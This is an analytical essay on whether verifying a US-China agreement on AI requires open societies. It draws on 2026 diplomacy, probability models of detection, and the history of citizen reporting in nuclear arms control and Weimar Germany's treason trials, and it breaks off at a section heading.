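# Does verifying AI agreements depend on open societies? Free press, whistleblowers and the record of arms control

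## What has to be checked, and where a free press and whistleblowers come in

Verification is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Nuclear arms control has depended on it since the Cold War, and researchers in a small field now study how states could verify an agreement to limit how they build or use artificial intelligence (AI), if they ever made one. Some of these states are open societies, with independent news media, free civic groups, laws that protect employees who report wrongdoing, and borders that people can cross freely. Others are closed societies, which lack most of these things, and their governments can punish or silence the people best placed to expose a violation.

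Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used to train new AI models. Chinese officials could start checking whether American companies were keeping to the cap by reading the newspapers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites public reports from 2023 and 2024 that leading AI companies had fallen short of safety commitments, rushed out products and suppressed whistleblowers, the insiders who deliberately report violations. American officials checking a Chinese company would be reading newspapers that the ruling party controls. Could each side check the other equally well, and if not, could anything make up the difference?

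### The talks between Washington and Beijing

As of early December 2026, the two governments have not agreed to limit AI. They have a dialogue, a planned alert channel and a spoken understanding about military decisions.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert channel to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at talks in New York on September 20, 2026. Each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent presented it as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty, that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky's (2026) Associated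 Press report, *Bessent*.

Beijing accepted within the week. After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the White House, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI as a whole, where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". In a speech on November 10, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report describes President Donald Trump as having agreed to the alert system in September but been reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. A week after the speech, no public statement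 had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control, but the report doesn't mention military operations or verification. On November 28, *Trump and Xi agreed to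 keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Little of this is easy to check. A government that wanted to hide an incident could choose not to report it through the alert channel. The understanding about human involvement is even harder to check, because a satellite photograph of a missile launcher cannot show whether an officer or a program gave the order to fire. The officers and the engineers who wrote the software would know, so evidence from people may be most of the evidence available for a promise of that kind.

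### What a state declares and what it hides

Verification is harder when the other side can easily conceal what it does. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts checking on a nuclear-armed rival with checking that a child brushes its teeth. Parents need no special tools because they can usually see whether the child is brushing, whereas information about a nuclear state may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. Harack puts AI near the nuclear end, partly because the industry is vast and technically complex, and partly because nearly everyone in it has a reason to keep secrets. Companies fear losing their trade advantage, and states fear that rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Yet without verification there may be no agreement at all, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state that cannot trust others to hold back may be unwilling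 to hold back itself.

Verifiers have to confirm what a state declares and find what it has not declared. For the first task, if a company reports that it trained a model on certain data with certain code, and that the model passed certain safety tests, the verifier has to establish that the model came from that process and that the test results are genuine. For the second, Baker and colleagues write that verifying large-scale AI means accounting for all the computing done in known data centers, in case somebody ran an unreported job there, and ruling out both undisclosed data centers and large scattered collections of chips that could do the same work.

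Finding undeclared activity is much harder than confirming a declaration, for reasons that have little to do with AI in particular. A false declaration has to stay consistent with everything else the verifier can measure, such as the number of chips in the building and the electricity they draw, whereas a secret site has no declaration to contradict. If a state bars inspectors from a declared site, the other parties can treat the refusal itself as a sign of guilt, which Baker and colleagues note is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. This doesn't help with a secret site, because inspectors have to know about a site before they can ask to see it. A verifier can also finish confirming a declaration, but a search that turns up nothing may mean either that there was nothing to find or that the searchers looked in the wrong place.

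An unreported job in a known data center is an intermediate case, because the verifier knows where to look and can compare the reported work with what the machines could have done. The verifier most needs someone to disclose what they know when the building itself is concealed.

### Instruments, inspectors and people who know

Evidence can reach a foreign government through three channels. The first is instruments outside the country, such as satellites, intercepted communications and other tools that arms control negotiators call national technical means. The second is inspectors inside the country, together with any devices the treaty lets them install. The third is people who know about the work, including the engineers and managers who do it, electricians, suppliers, accountants, neighbours, and the journalists any of them might speak to. Arms control writers call the deliberate use of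 such people societal verification. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of AI verification that together draw on all three channels. Three of the layers are technical, and three depend on staff or on intelligence agencies.

Political openness mainly affects the people involved. Satellites pass over both Texas and Inner Mongolia, and a treaty can give inspectors the same rights in both places, but it cannot easily equalise the risk that a technician in each place takes by talking.

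The effect goes further because the channels also help one another. An analyst of satellite images works faster with a local news story about an odd new substation. An inspector learns more from interviewing people who expect to keep their jobs and their freedom afterwards. A closed society can therefore make instruments and inspectors less effective, even if it jams no sensors, because they have less information to work with.

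Proposals for AI agreements already rely on whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists what they could reveal: undeclared clusters of chips, new chips that a manufacturer diverts from monitoring, and prohibited research. It argues that people working on a secret project may fear what they are building, and that a government that knows this has one more reason not to start. Under the draft, whistleblower reports would supplement each party's own intelligence gathering. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic. They think whistleblower programs are simple to set up and have precedents, but that how well they work is unclear and depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are.

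A little probability shows what is at stake when nobody says anything. Let *p* be the chance, before any search, that a state runs a hidden data center, and *m* the chance that every channel would miss it if it existed. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that the site exists after a search has found nothing is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

To use invented numbers, suppose *p* is 20 percent and instruments and inspectors together would miss the site half the time. In an open country, suppose workers and reporters would also fail to expose it half the time. If the two failures are independent, *m* is 25 percent, and a clean search lowers the suspicion from 20 percent to about 6. If people in a closed country would stay silent 95 percent of the time, *m* is 47.5 percent, and the same clean search leaves the suspicion at about 11 percent, nearly twice as high. The suspicion falls less in the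 closed country because people there would probably stay silent even if the site existed, so their silence is almost no evidence against it.

The same calculation shows how better instruments could shrink the problem. If instruments and inspectors missed only one hidden site in twenty, the remaining suspicion would be about 0.6 percent in the open country and 1.2 percent in the closed one. The ratio would hardly change, but few governments would refuse a treaty over so small a difference. So how much openness matters depends a good deal on how much the other channels can detect, which varies with what is being controlled.

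### What openness consists of

"Openness" is too vague for technical use unless we divide it into parts. Four parts matter for verification, and each serves a different purpose.

Journalists in an independent press can test a source's story, protect the source's name and publish where foreign governments will read it. A free civil society, meaning unions, universities, environmental groups and professional bodies that the state does not run, includes people who can piece together scattered facts and understand them. A villager may notice trucks at night, but it often takes a specialist who is independent of the government to explain what they are doing there. Legal protection for whistleblowers forbids employers to dismiss or sue them for reporting. Freedom to leave the country gives insiders a last resort, since they can then talk out of their government's reach. Defectors, who report a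 violation by fleeing to another state, need this freedom most when their own government denies it.

A country can have some of these features without the others. Communist Yugoslavia let its citizens take jobs in West Germany from the 1960s on, while the party kept control of politics at home. Several members of the European Union had a free press for decades but no general law to protect whistleblowers until an EU directive of 2019 required one. Legal protection also tends not to cover the disclosures a treaty would need. The United States protects many employees who report fraud or danger, but prosecutors can charge an official who gives classified information to a newspaper, and a secret military AI project would be classified. A closed state can reward workers who report wrongdoing at a factory to the ministry, while imprisoning those who report the ministry's own wrongdoing to a foreigner.

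None of the four is the same as holding elections, either. Under British rule, Hong Kong had a lively press and its people could leave, though London appointed its governor. A government that wins a contested vote can still jail reporters. So whether democracies keep their treaties better is a separate question from whether outsiders can find out when a state breaks one. A democracy with tight official secrecy could be hard to check on the activities a treaty limits.

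### Three possible answers

One answer is that openness is necessary. If instruments and inspectors cannot reliably find a concealed program, then only people who know about it can reveal it, and they will not speak if doing so would ruin them. An agreement with a closed state would then be less trustworthy than one with an open state, however well it was written. The case for this view would be strongest if closed states had hidden large violations for years and open states had been unable to. If open states have kept comparable secrets despite a free press, the advantage of openness is smaller than the argument supposes.

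The opposite view is that instruments and inspectors are enough under any regime. Its supporters can point to methods that don't depend on anyone's candour. Harack describes computations in which one party runs an agreed program on its own private data, and the other party sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this, using code that the parties could inspect beforehand. Harack concedes that the commercial technology behind it might not survive a determined attack by the United States or China, and proposes a more secure neutral data center that both sides would oversee. Baker and colleagues think that any one of their verification layers, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, but that states could probably circumvent the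 chip-based ones until there is much more research. Even with better cryptography, these computations can check only the data a state supplies, so somebody still has to find any cluster the state has not declared.

The remaining possibility is that openness helps but other measures can replace it. A treaty might allow more inspections in a country with no free press, or offer people who would otherwise keep quiet a way to leave the country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum guarantees for whistleblowers, reporting channels that work under intense state surveillance, and interviews with AI staff in neutral places with guarantees of their safety. It rates the whistleblower programs and the interviews as highly feasible within a year. They could plausibly be set up that quickly, but engineers may be too afraid to use them, and unused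 programs could not replace openness.

The substitutes also differ in whether they need the closed state's permission. Another state can offer asylum without it, but interviews abroad require the closed state to let its engineers travel and talk in private. A government that agrees to such interviews gives a few people, for a limited purpose, some of the freedom whose absence made the substitutes necessary.

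## Proposals to let citizens report their own governments, from Bohr to Rotblat

Arguments that arms control needs openness are almost as old as the atomic bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned of the American and British bomb project that autumn. By the next summer he was warning President Franklin Roosevelt about the arms race that would follow the war. Bohr (1950) made his wartime memoranda public in *Open Letter to the United Nations*. In the first, he told Roosevelt that nations could prevent a competition "prepared in secrecy" only by exchanging information and being open about their industry, including military preparations. In the second, from March 1945, he added that every major technical enterprise would have to accept international control. By 1950 the United Nations talks on atomic energy had failed, and Bohr went further, asking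 for an "open world" in which social conditions and technical projects in every country would be common knowledge. He wrote that only "full mutual openness" could guarantee common security.

Bohr addressed his proposal for an open world to governments and didn't suggest that citizens inform on them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr understood such openness would be out of character for the Soviet Union. Bohr had hoped to overcome this by consulting Moscow very early, while it was still an ally.

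Andrei Sakharov helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, Sakharov (1975) called disarmament and international confidence "inconceivable without an open society", by which he meant one with freedom of information and conscience, the right to publish, and the right to travel and to choose where to live. He also wanted international inspection groups, but thought they presupposed greater social openness. As an example of the missing freedoms, he cited the 300,000 Germans who wished to leave the Soviet Union for West Germany and faced a sixty-year queue under a quota of 5,000 a year. His wife, Yelena Bonner, read the lecture in Oslo because the Soviet authorities would not let him go.

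Neither physicist explained how openness would reveal a hidden missile. Sakharov's argument was mainly about trust, and foreigners have less reason to believe a government that deceives its own people. But a repressive government can still keep a treaty that suits it. To give openness a technical role, someone had to specify who would notice a violation, whom they would tell and what would happen next. American researchers had tried to do so in the late 1950s.

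### One leak is enough

Seymour Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) reported on a Columbia University study of whether inspectors could police a ban on producing major weapons. Melman, who taught industrial engineering there, estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of labour. Inspectors could closely watch some steps, such as the machining of precision gyroscopes, but they had little hope of finding well-hidden finished missiles or of controlling guidance electronics that a builder could assemble from parts sold in radio shops.

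All these evasions needed people to carry them out, however, and Melman proposed to recruit those people as informants through what he called "inspection by the people". The treaty would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would have broadcasting time to explain what to look for, and would protect informants, if necessary by helping them move abroad. Melman thought that even one defector would reveal a secret program. In an article from the same year, quoted in Bansak (2012), he wrote that "only one leak of information" would be enough to frustrate the use of a secret stockpile.

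The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that *n* people know about a violation, and that each has a probability *p* of disclosing it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 300 insiders and a *p* of 0.1 percent, the chance of a disclosure within the year is 26 percent. If *p* is 1 percent, it is 95 percent. The chance also reaches 95 percent if *p* stays at 0.1 percent but the 300 people have to keep the secret for ten years. Melman's missile program would be almost impossible to hide on these assumptions. Even if each worker had only a one in ten thousand chance of disclosing it per year, the chance of a leak across 40,000 man-years would be 98 percent.

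The formula assumes that each insider's chance of talking stays the same "whatever the others do", but people on a secret project have usually passed the same vetting and live under the same police. Suppose that in four projects out of five the whole staff is too loyal or too frightened to talk, while in the fifth each person has a 5 percent chance of talking. The average is still 1 percent, so for 300 people the formula still gives a 95 percent chance of a leak. The true chance is 20 percent, because only the fifth project can leak, and it almost always does. A staff of 3,000 would not help, because the extra people in the other four projects would be just as unwilling to talk.

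Ignorance instead reduces *n*. If each person who knows what a project is for has a 1 percent chance of disclosing it in a given year, the chance of at least one disclosure that year is 95 percent when all 300 people working on it know, but 14 percent when only 15 do.

Melman, the main author of the idea, recognised all of these limits. He noted that American factory workers often made parts without knowing their end use, sometimes because managers withheld it. Governments could draw on strong ideological commitment, as the organisers of secret arms production in Weimar Germany and in Palestine had done, and a government that ruled by terror could silence even people who resented the program. He therefore conceded that inspection in the Soviet sphere could not count on much public help and would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectorate. He hoped only that repeated invitations to cooperate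 might gradually make cooperation possible.

### Laws, rewards and a game with hidden bombs

Lewis Bohn, who had independently reached a similar idea at RAND, wanted inspectors to use "non-physical inspection", which Bansak describes as targeting the knowledge of violations in people's minds. Its main attraction, according to the abstract of RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960), is that it applies to many different kinds of agreement. Inspectors need different instruments to find reactors and biological weapons, but in either case somebody knows about the violation.

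For that knowledge to come out, the law would have to stop treating disclosure as treason. In *Societal Verification*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) quotes two early drafts of such a law. Bohn's would have required every participating government to criminalise concealing a violation from the international agency. Failing to publicise that law would itself have been a major violation. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote a clause for a revised United Nations Charter that required anyone with information about a violation to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would regulate rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families, and no nation could penalise them "directly or indirectly".

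The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a role for citizens as early as 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. Szilard (1961) later worked out the incentives in detail in *On Disarmament*. He doubted that any number of foreign inspectors could find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide. He imagined the American president declaring on television that reporting a hidden bomb was a patriotic duty. An informant who exposed a major violation would receive a million dollars tax-free and could take the money abroad.

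Szilard saw two problems with this. People would tire of looking if there was nothing to find, and the speech would make no sense in Moscow. The president could blame a violation on overzealous subordinates, but Soviet citizens would find it hard to believe that any agency had acted against its government's orders. Szilard concluded that each country might need its own way of convincing the others.

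Szilard proposed a game for the United States in which small committees would hide real bombs and rockets and earn a yearly bonus for as long as nobody found them. The government would deposit a sealed envelope describing each hiding place with an international commission, mixed with envelopes that held blank paper. Citizens would hunt for the weapons and collect rewards. By opening a random sample of envelopes from time to time, other countries could estimate how long a bomb usually stayed hidden. Szilard argued that a bomb hidden illegally, outside the game, would be just as likely to be found.

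The game would replace guesses about *p* with a measurement. It would also give informants some cover, since anyone who exposed a real violation could claim to have been playing. But the measurement is valid only if people treat both kinds of bomb alike. In a country where the police might punish people for reporting the wrong kind, they would hesitate to report either, or report only when they felt sure that the government approved.

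Szilard discussed citizen reporting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1960. He came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider it, but less sure that it could create the necessary conditions even if it wanted to. Khrushchev had already accepted the idea in public. Barry Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971) cites a *New York Times* report from September 1960 in which Khrushchev told a scientist that he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time". The offer did not commit him to anything, because there was no treaty to attach it to.

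### What people told the pollsters in 1958

Melman wanted to know whether ordinary people would report violations, so William Evan, a Columbia sociologist, organised a poll of 3,629 people in six countries in March 1958. Respondents were first asked whether they favoured a worldwide organisation that would carry out regular inspections to make sure no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. They were then asked whether it should be each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them, and finally whether they themselves would report "someone" in their country who they knew was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

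| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal, and it did in four of the countries, but in the United States it rose. Some Americans who opposed inspection said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those willing to report often said that citizens should obey the law. This mildly supports the idea, shared by Bohn and by Clark and Sohn, of writing a duty to report into law.

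Across the six countries, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of other respondents. Rotblat later took this to mean that scientists and engineers were the key group for citizen reporting, and they would be the people best able to recognise a secret weapons program. But the poll reached only 51 of them, so the 84 percent has a margin of error of about ten points, even if they were a fair sample.

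The wording is a more serious problem because, as Portnoy pointed out, nobody knows how many people took "someone" to include their own government. It is much easier to promise to report a criminal who is hiding a bomb than a government ministry that is hiding one. Answering the pollster also carried no risk. Evan himself warned that people might hold their opinions only weakly on such a new question.

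The poll's main limitation is that it covered only democracies. Evan regretted that he could not survey people in the Soviet Union and its allies, and Melman doubted that anyone could have interpreted their answers. A later survey also found overwhelming support, but it was conducted in Norway, which is also a democracy. The poll therefore offers some evidence of goodwill in open societies but none about closed ones.

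The difficulty exists in democracies too. Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim, who are from Malaysia, India and Egypt, debated the idea in *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*. Rajagopalan warned that officials might treat Indians who took part as unpatriotic or as dangers to national security. She added that many people in former colonies see arms control as a tool of Western domination and so might not want to help.

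### Portnoy's four conditions in a closed state

Having enough people willing to report is only one of four conditions Portnoy set out for a reporting system to work. Those people must also have a secure way to reach the authority and be able to recognize a violation, and the authority must be able to tell whether a report is true.

Portnoy thought willingness was the hardest to establish. He could not see how anyone would deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to leave, if a hostile government objected. A national law requiring people to report wouldn't help much if the government was plainly hiding something, because people given contradictory signals usually do nothing. Portnoy did mention the contrary argument that autocracy breeds resentment and so might produce more informants than the West. He also noted that Soviet citizens had a tradition of helping to enforce the law,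 though by reporting their neighbours rather than their government.

Portnoy adopted Melman's suggestion of using the ordinary post as a secure channel. The inspectorate would keep mailing itself test letters from all over the country, and any that went missing would be evidence of tampering. This would catch a government that destroyed letters, but it might not catch one that opened, copied and resealed them, delivered them on time, and then arrested the writers. Melman hoped that careful choice of inks, papers and adhesives would expose such tampering. Others suggested telephone offices for anonymous calls, or a radio transmitter in every home. Portnoy thought these intruded on sovereignty more than governments would accept, but informants in a closed state would need them most.

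People in a closed state also know less about what their government is doing. An American negotiator quoted by Portnoy said that even high Soviet officials knew only part of what was going on. Melman proposed advertising the signs of a violation, such as unusual machine tolerances, so that workers could recognise what they were making. But to make the scheme acceptable to Moscow, Portnoy suggested letting each government veto what the international authority told its people, which would let a government block advertisements describing its own violation.

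Judging the reports is the part of citizen reporting that depends least on the informant's freedom. Portnoy was encouraged by the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95 percent of them without having to consult the government concerned. For arms control, he proposed sending each report to a rival power, which would compare it with its satellite photographs and other intelligence. If suspicion remained, the accused government would have to answer and might have to admit inspectors. This could work against a closed state, but fewer public records would be available to confirm a story, and the government could swamp the system with false reports. Confronting the government with a true report might also help it identify the author.

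A closed state therefore fails the first condition badly and weakens the next two, while the last depends on instruments and inspectors. Portnoy accepted much of this in his proposal for verifying a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which satellites could not tell from missiles with one. Each side would accept letters from the other's citizens, but only as a supplement. To check compliance, the United States would rely mainly on a ban on flight tests, which outsiders could monitor, and the Soviet Union would rely mainly on the openness of American society.

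### Rotblat's answer on Iraq

Interest in citizen reporting faded later in the 1960s. Bansak links this to an intensifying Cold War and to the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which let governments look for violations without citizens' help. Rotblat revived the idea after the Soviet collapse, named it societal verification, and intended it for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. He wrote that verification that is 90 to 95 percent effective is generally acceptable for other weapons, but that in a world without nuclear weapons, a state that hid even a few could blackmail everyone else.

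Under Rotblat's plan, citizens would have a right and a civic duty to report their own governments, and the treaty would require each country to write this into national law. Organisations of scientists would also watch for colleagues who changed jobs or stopped publishing without explanation. Rotblat hoped that education would create a loyalty to mankind above loyalty to the nation.

Rotblat acknowledged the general view that such reporting would fail in undemocratic countries, and considered Iraq under Saddam Hussein as a test case. He argued that once most of the world had signed the treaty, other states would treat Iraq's refusal to join as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons, and would respond with economic sanctions and strict import controls. If Iraq joined, it would have to accept the reporting law and international monitoring offices in the country. Iraqis would then find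 it easier to report, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A refusal to sign would at least be visible, and other states could act on it without help from any Iraqi. If Saddam signed, though, the treaty would change Iraqi law but leave the secret police in place. An office in Baghdad would be of little use to an engineer who expected the police to photograph visitors and question their families. Rotblat even proposed that the authority disregard anonymous reports, to discourage hoaxes. That is sensible in a democracy, but in Saddam's Iraq it would have excluded almost everyone with a reason to be afraid. He did concede that inspectors would need to be much more vigilant in undemocratic countries, which is close to what Melman had said 35 years earlier.

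The plan has never been tested in a treaty. According to the Princeton workshop report, a "Rotblat clause" came up in the negotiations for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but states did not agree to it.

### Societal verification without the whistleblower

By then some specialists were using Rotblat's term for a different method. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), by a group of mostly American experts, defined societal verification as states or international bodies using information generated by individuals and expert communities. Analysts would study commercial satellite images, social media, shared photographs and attempts to buy sensitive materials. They would not rely on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies".

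Secrecy and treason laws were one reason for caution. In the United States, giving defence information to someone not entitled to it can bring ten years in prison. Russia's 2012 treason law covers helping an international organisation in ways directed against Russian security, and China defines state secrets so broadly that judges have wide discretion. A treaty could require members to change such laws, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to outlaw private chemical weapons. But the group thought that any protection for whistleblowers would have to exclude classified information, which would leave out most evidence of a secret weapons program. It also expected fear of reprisal to be a greater obstacle than loyalty where governments have little respect for individual rights.

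Without whistleblowers, verification no longer requires one person to take an enormous risk, but most of the new evidence still comes from people. They post on social media only what they dare to, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned that repressive governments could use the same tools to suppress dissent and plant false information. Technical protection for users has failed before. Haystack, a program designed to help Iranians evade censorship during the 2009 election protests, won praise and an export licence from the US government, but it still let others identify its users.

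## Violations by states with a free press: Weimar Germany, South Korea and the United States

Germany's illegal rearmament in the 1920s continued despite repeated leaks. This case tests Melman's view that one leak would be enough to expose a secret weapons program. The Weimar Republic (1919–1933) had rival parties, a varied press and a constitution that promised freedom of expression. For seven years it also had foreign inspectors, so we can compare what journalists and inspectors found out about the same government.

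### What the Treaty of Versailles banned and what the army did

The peace treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men. It prohibited an air force, submarines, tanks and poison gas, and barred clubs and veterans' societies from giving military training. Allied commissions began checking compliance in 1920. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US arms control agency, describe the commissions' difficulties. The commission that watched the army had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men for the whole country. German liaison officers sometimes failed to appear, which gave those in charge of factories and barracks an excuse to turn the inspectors away. The commissions had no power to punish anyone and could only report to the Allied governments.

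Under General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded it from 1920 to 1926, the German army kept a disguised general staff, trained short-term recruits and supplied weapons during the fighting with Polish insurgents in Upper Silesia. In March 1922 it signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. It also negotiated with the Soviets over shells, poison gas, flight training and, later, tanks. Seeckt wrote that "even the official knowledge" of the German government had to be excluded, but leading ministers in every cabinet of the decade knew roughly what was going on, and some helped.

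Burns and Urquidi concluded from research in captured German documents that the inspectors had missed no important evasion, though they warned that people who break treaties may not leave documents for historians. Germany's early dealings with Russia are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The Allies did not know about these dealings, which became public only in 1926, and inspectors in Germany had no right to visit a factory in Moscow.

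### Treason trials for reporting violations

Pacifist journalists published much of what the army was hiding, and the state put some of them on trial. In *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, Tscheu (2026) reconstructs four of these trials from court and ministry files.

Felix Fechenbach, a former secretary to Bavaria's first republican premier, passed information about paramilitary groups in Bavaria to the foreign press and to the Berlin office of a London news agency. In October 1922 a special court in Munich sentenced him to five years for this. The historian Friedrich Thimme, an expert witness, had testified that some of the reports helped Germany because they exposed groups that wanted to split Bavaria off with French support. The judge disregarded this testimony but later announced that he had followed the expert completely. Bavaria eventually pardoned Fechenbach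 under pressure from Berlin, but only together with Adolf Hitler.

Early in 1923, just after French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, Walter Oehme wrote about recruiting by nationalist groups and a secret meeting at which the chancellor, the army chief and the leaders of Prussia discussed a self-defence force for the eastern border. The supreme court in Leipzig, the Reichsgericht, tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to a year in prison. It declared all his reports untrue, although the defence minister and the Prussian interior minister had secretly agreed in January 1923 to coordinate their forces.

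In March 1925 eighty soldiers drowned when a ferry sank during an exercise on the river Weser. Berthold Jacob wrote in *Das Andere Deutschland*, a pacifist newspaper edited by Friedrich Küster, that many of the dead were temporary volunteers whom the army was training in addition to the 100,000 soldiers it was permitted. In 1928 the supreme court sentenced both men to nine months, but an amnesty spared them from serving the sentence.

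The best-known trial followed a March 1929 article in *Die Weltbühne*, a magazine edited by Carl von Ossietzky. The article's author, Walter Kreiser, accused the army of building an illegal air force and working with the Red Army. In November 1931 a court sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison. Kreiser fled to France, where he published reports on the secret trial. Ossietzky, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, went to prison in May 1932 and was released in December under another amnesty.

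Prosecutors relied on two laws the republic had inherited from the empire. Section 92 of the criminal code made it treason to publish news that had to stay secret from other governments for "the good of the Reich", and the Espionage Act of 1914 punished the betrayal of military secrets. Sentences could range from six months in a fortress, a mild confinement that many political prisoners considered honourable, to fifteen years in a penitentiary.

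The journalists argued that they were exposing breaches of a treaty that Germany had signed. In the Oehme judgment, the court answered that Versailles bound the German state and not its citizens, who owed loyalty to their own country alone. Exposing something unlawful could therefore still be treason. A false report could also be treason, because foreign governments might act on it. Bohn, Clark and Sohn later proposed the opposite, a legal duty to report breaches.

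Ludwig Ebermayer, the chief prosecutor until 1926, argued in 1922 that news of an illegal arms depot did Germany little harm, whereas prosecuting the person who reported it suggested that the government had wanted to hide it. An American newspaper likewise said the *Weltbühne* verdict had "effectively confirmed the accusation". Foreign governments could therefore learn something from a treason trial, but usually not much, because the court also convicted people for reports it considered false, and the Foreign Office pressed for verdicts of "attempted" treason, presumably to avoid confirming that there was a real secret.

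### Few convictions, and few people who wanted to tell

Mathias Hanten, whose count Tscheu relies on, found that the supreme court convicted journalists of treason only eleven times. Most of those convicted were communists. Their sentences averaged eighteen months in a fortress, and none went to a penitentiary. Critics of the courts spoke of more than 600 treason convictions in a single year, but Ebermayer replied that this was the number of pending cases, since prosecutors had to open a file on every complaint.

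Tscheu's main finding is that the Foreign Office had more influence over these cases than the Defence Ministry, at least until Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann died in 1929. The court held that only the Foreign Office could say what the good of the Reich required at a given moment. In 1925 the ministries suspended all pending cases to avoid disturbing the negotiations for the Locarno treaties, which were to reconcile Germany with its western neighbours. Up to 1928 no case against a pacifist writer came to trial if the Foreign Office opposed it. The diplomats disliked the articles as much as the generals did, but considered the publicity of a trial worse. By 1931 the diplomats had lost much of their influence, and the court followed the army's expert opinion against Ossietzky and Kreiser.

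Tscheu infers that the trials did little to deter anyone, and quotes Jacob's remark that he and his supporters were "unconcerned" about prosecution. That may be true of a few committed pacifists, but court files can't show how many editors dropped a story, and they are even weaker evidence about the soldiers and clerks who might have supplied one. Journalists got markedly lighter sentences than others convicted of treason, so a clerk who handed over a document probably had more to fear than the editor who printed it.

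The reporting was weak, as one would expect if insiders were afraid to talk. According to the prosecutors' files, Jacob's article rested mainly on hearsay and was false. The ministries thought most pacifist reports were exaggerated, inaccurate or invented. The ministries had an interest in saying so, and the Oehme case shows that an official finding of "untrue" was weak evidence that a report was false, but Tscheu broadly accepts their criticism. The court also blamed Küster and Jacob for publishing instead of informing the authorities first. Their lawyers answered that the Defence Ministry never responded to such reports, and a later defence minister, Wilhelm Groener, admitted that in the mid-1920s nobody had known which office should receive them.

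But most Germans who knew about the rearmament approved of it. Other European states had not disarmed as the treaty foresaw, and historians speak of a "defense consensus" that crossed party lines. Paul Levi, a Social Democrat who defended the accused in the 1928 trial, said that nobody in his party's parliamentary group seriously opposed illegal rearmament. The republican press did not object to Oehme's conviction. A government led by Social Democrats continued its predecessor's policy of bringing the army's secret program under state control. This consensus arose without a dictatorship to enforce it, and it kept many insiders quiet.

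### The revelations of December 1926

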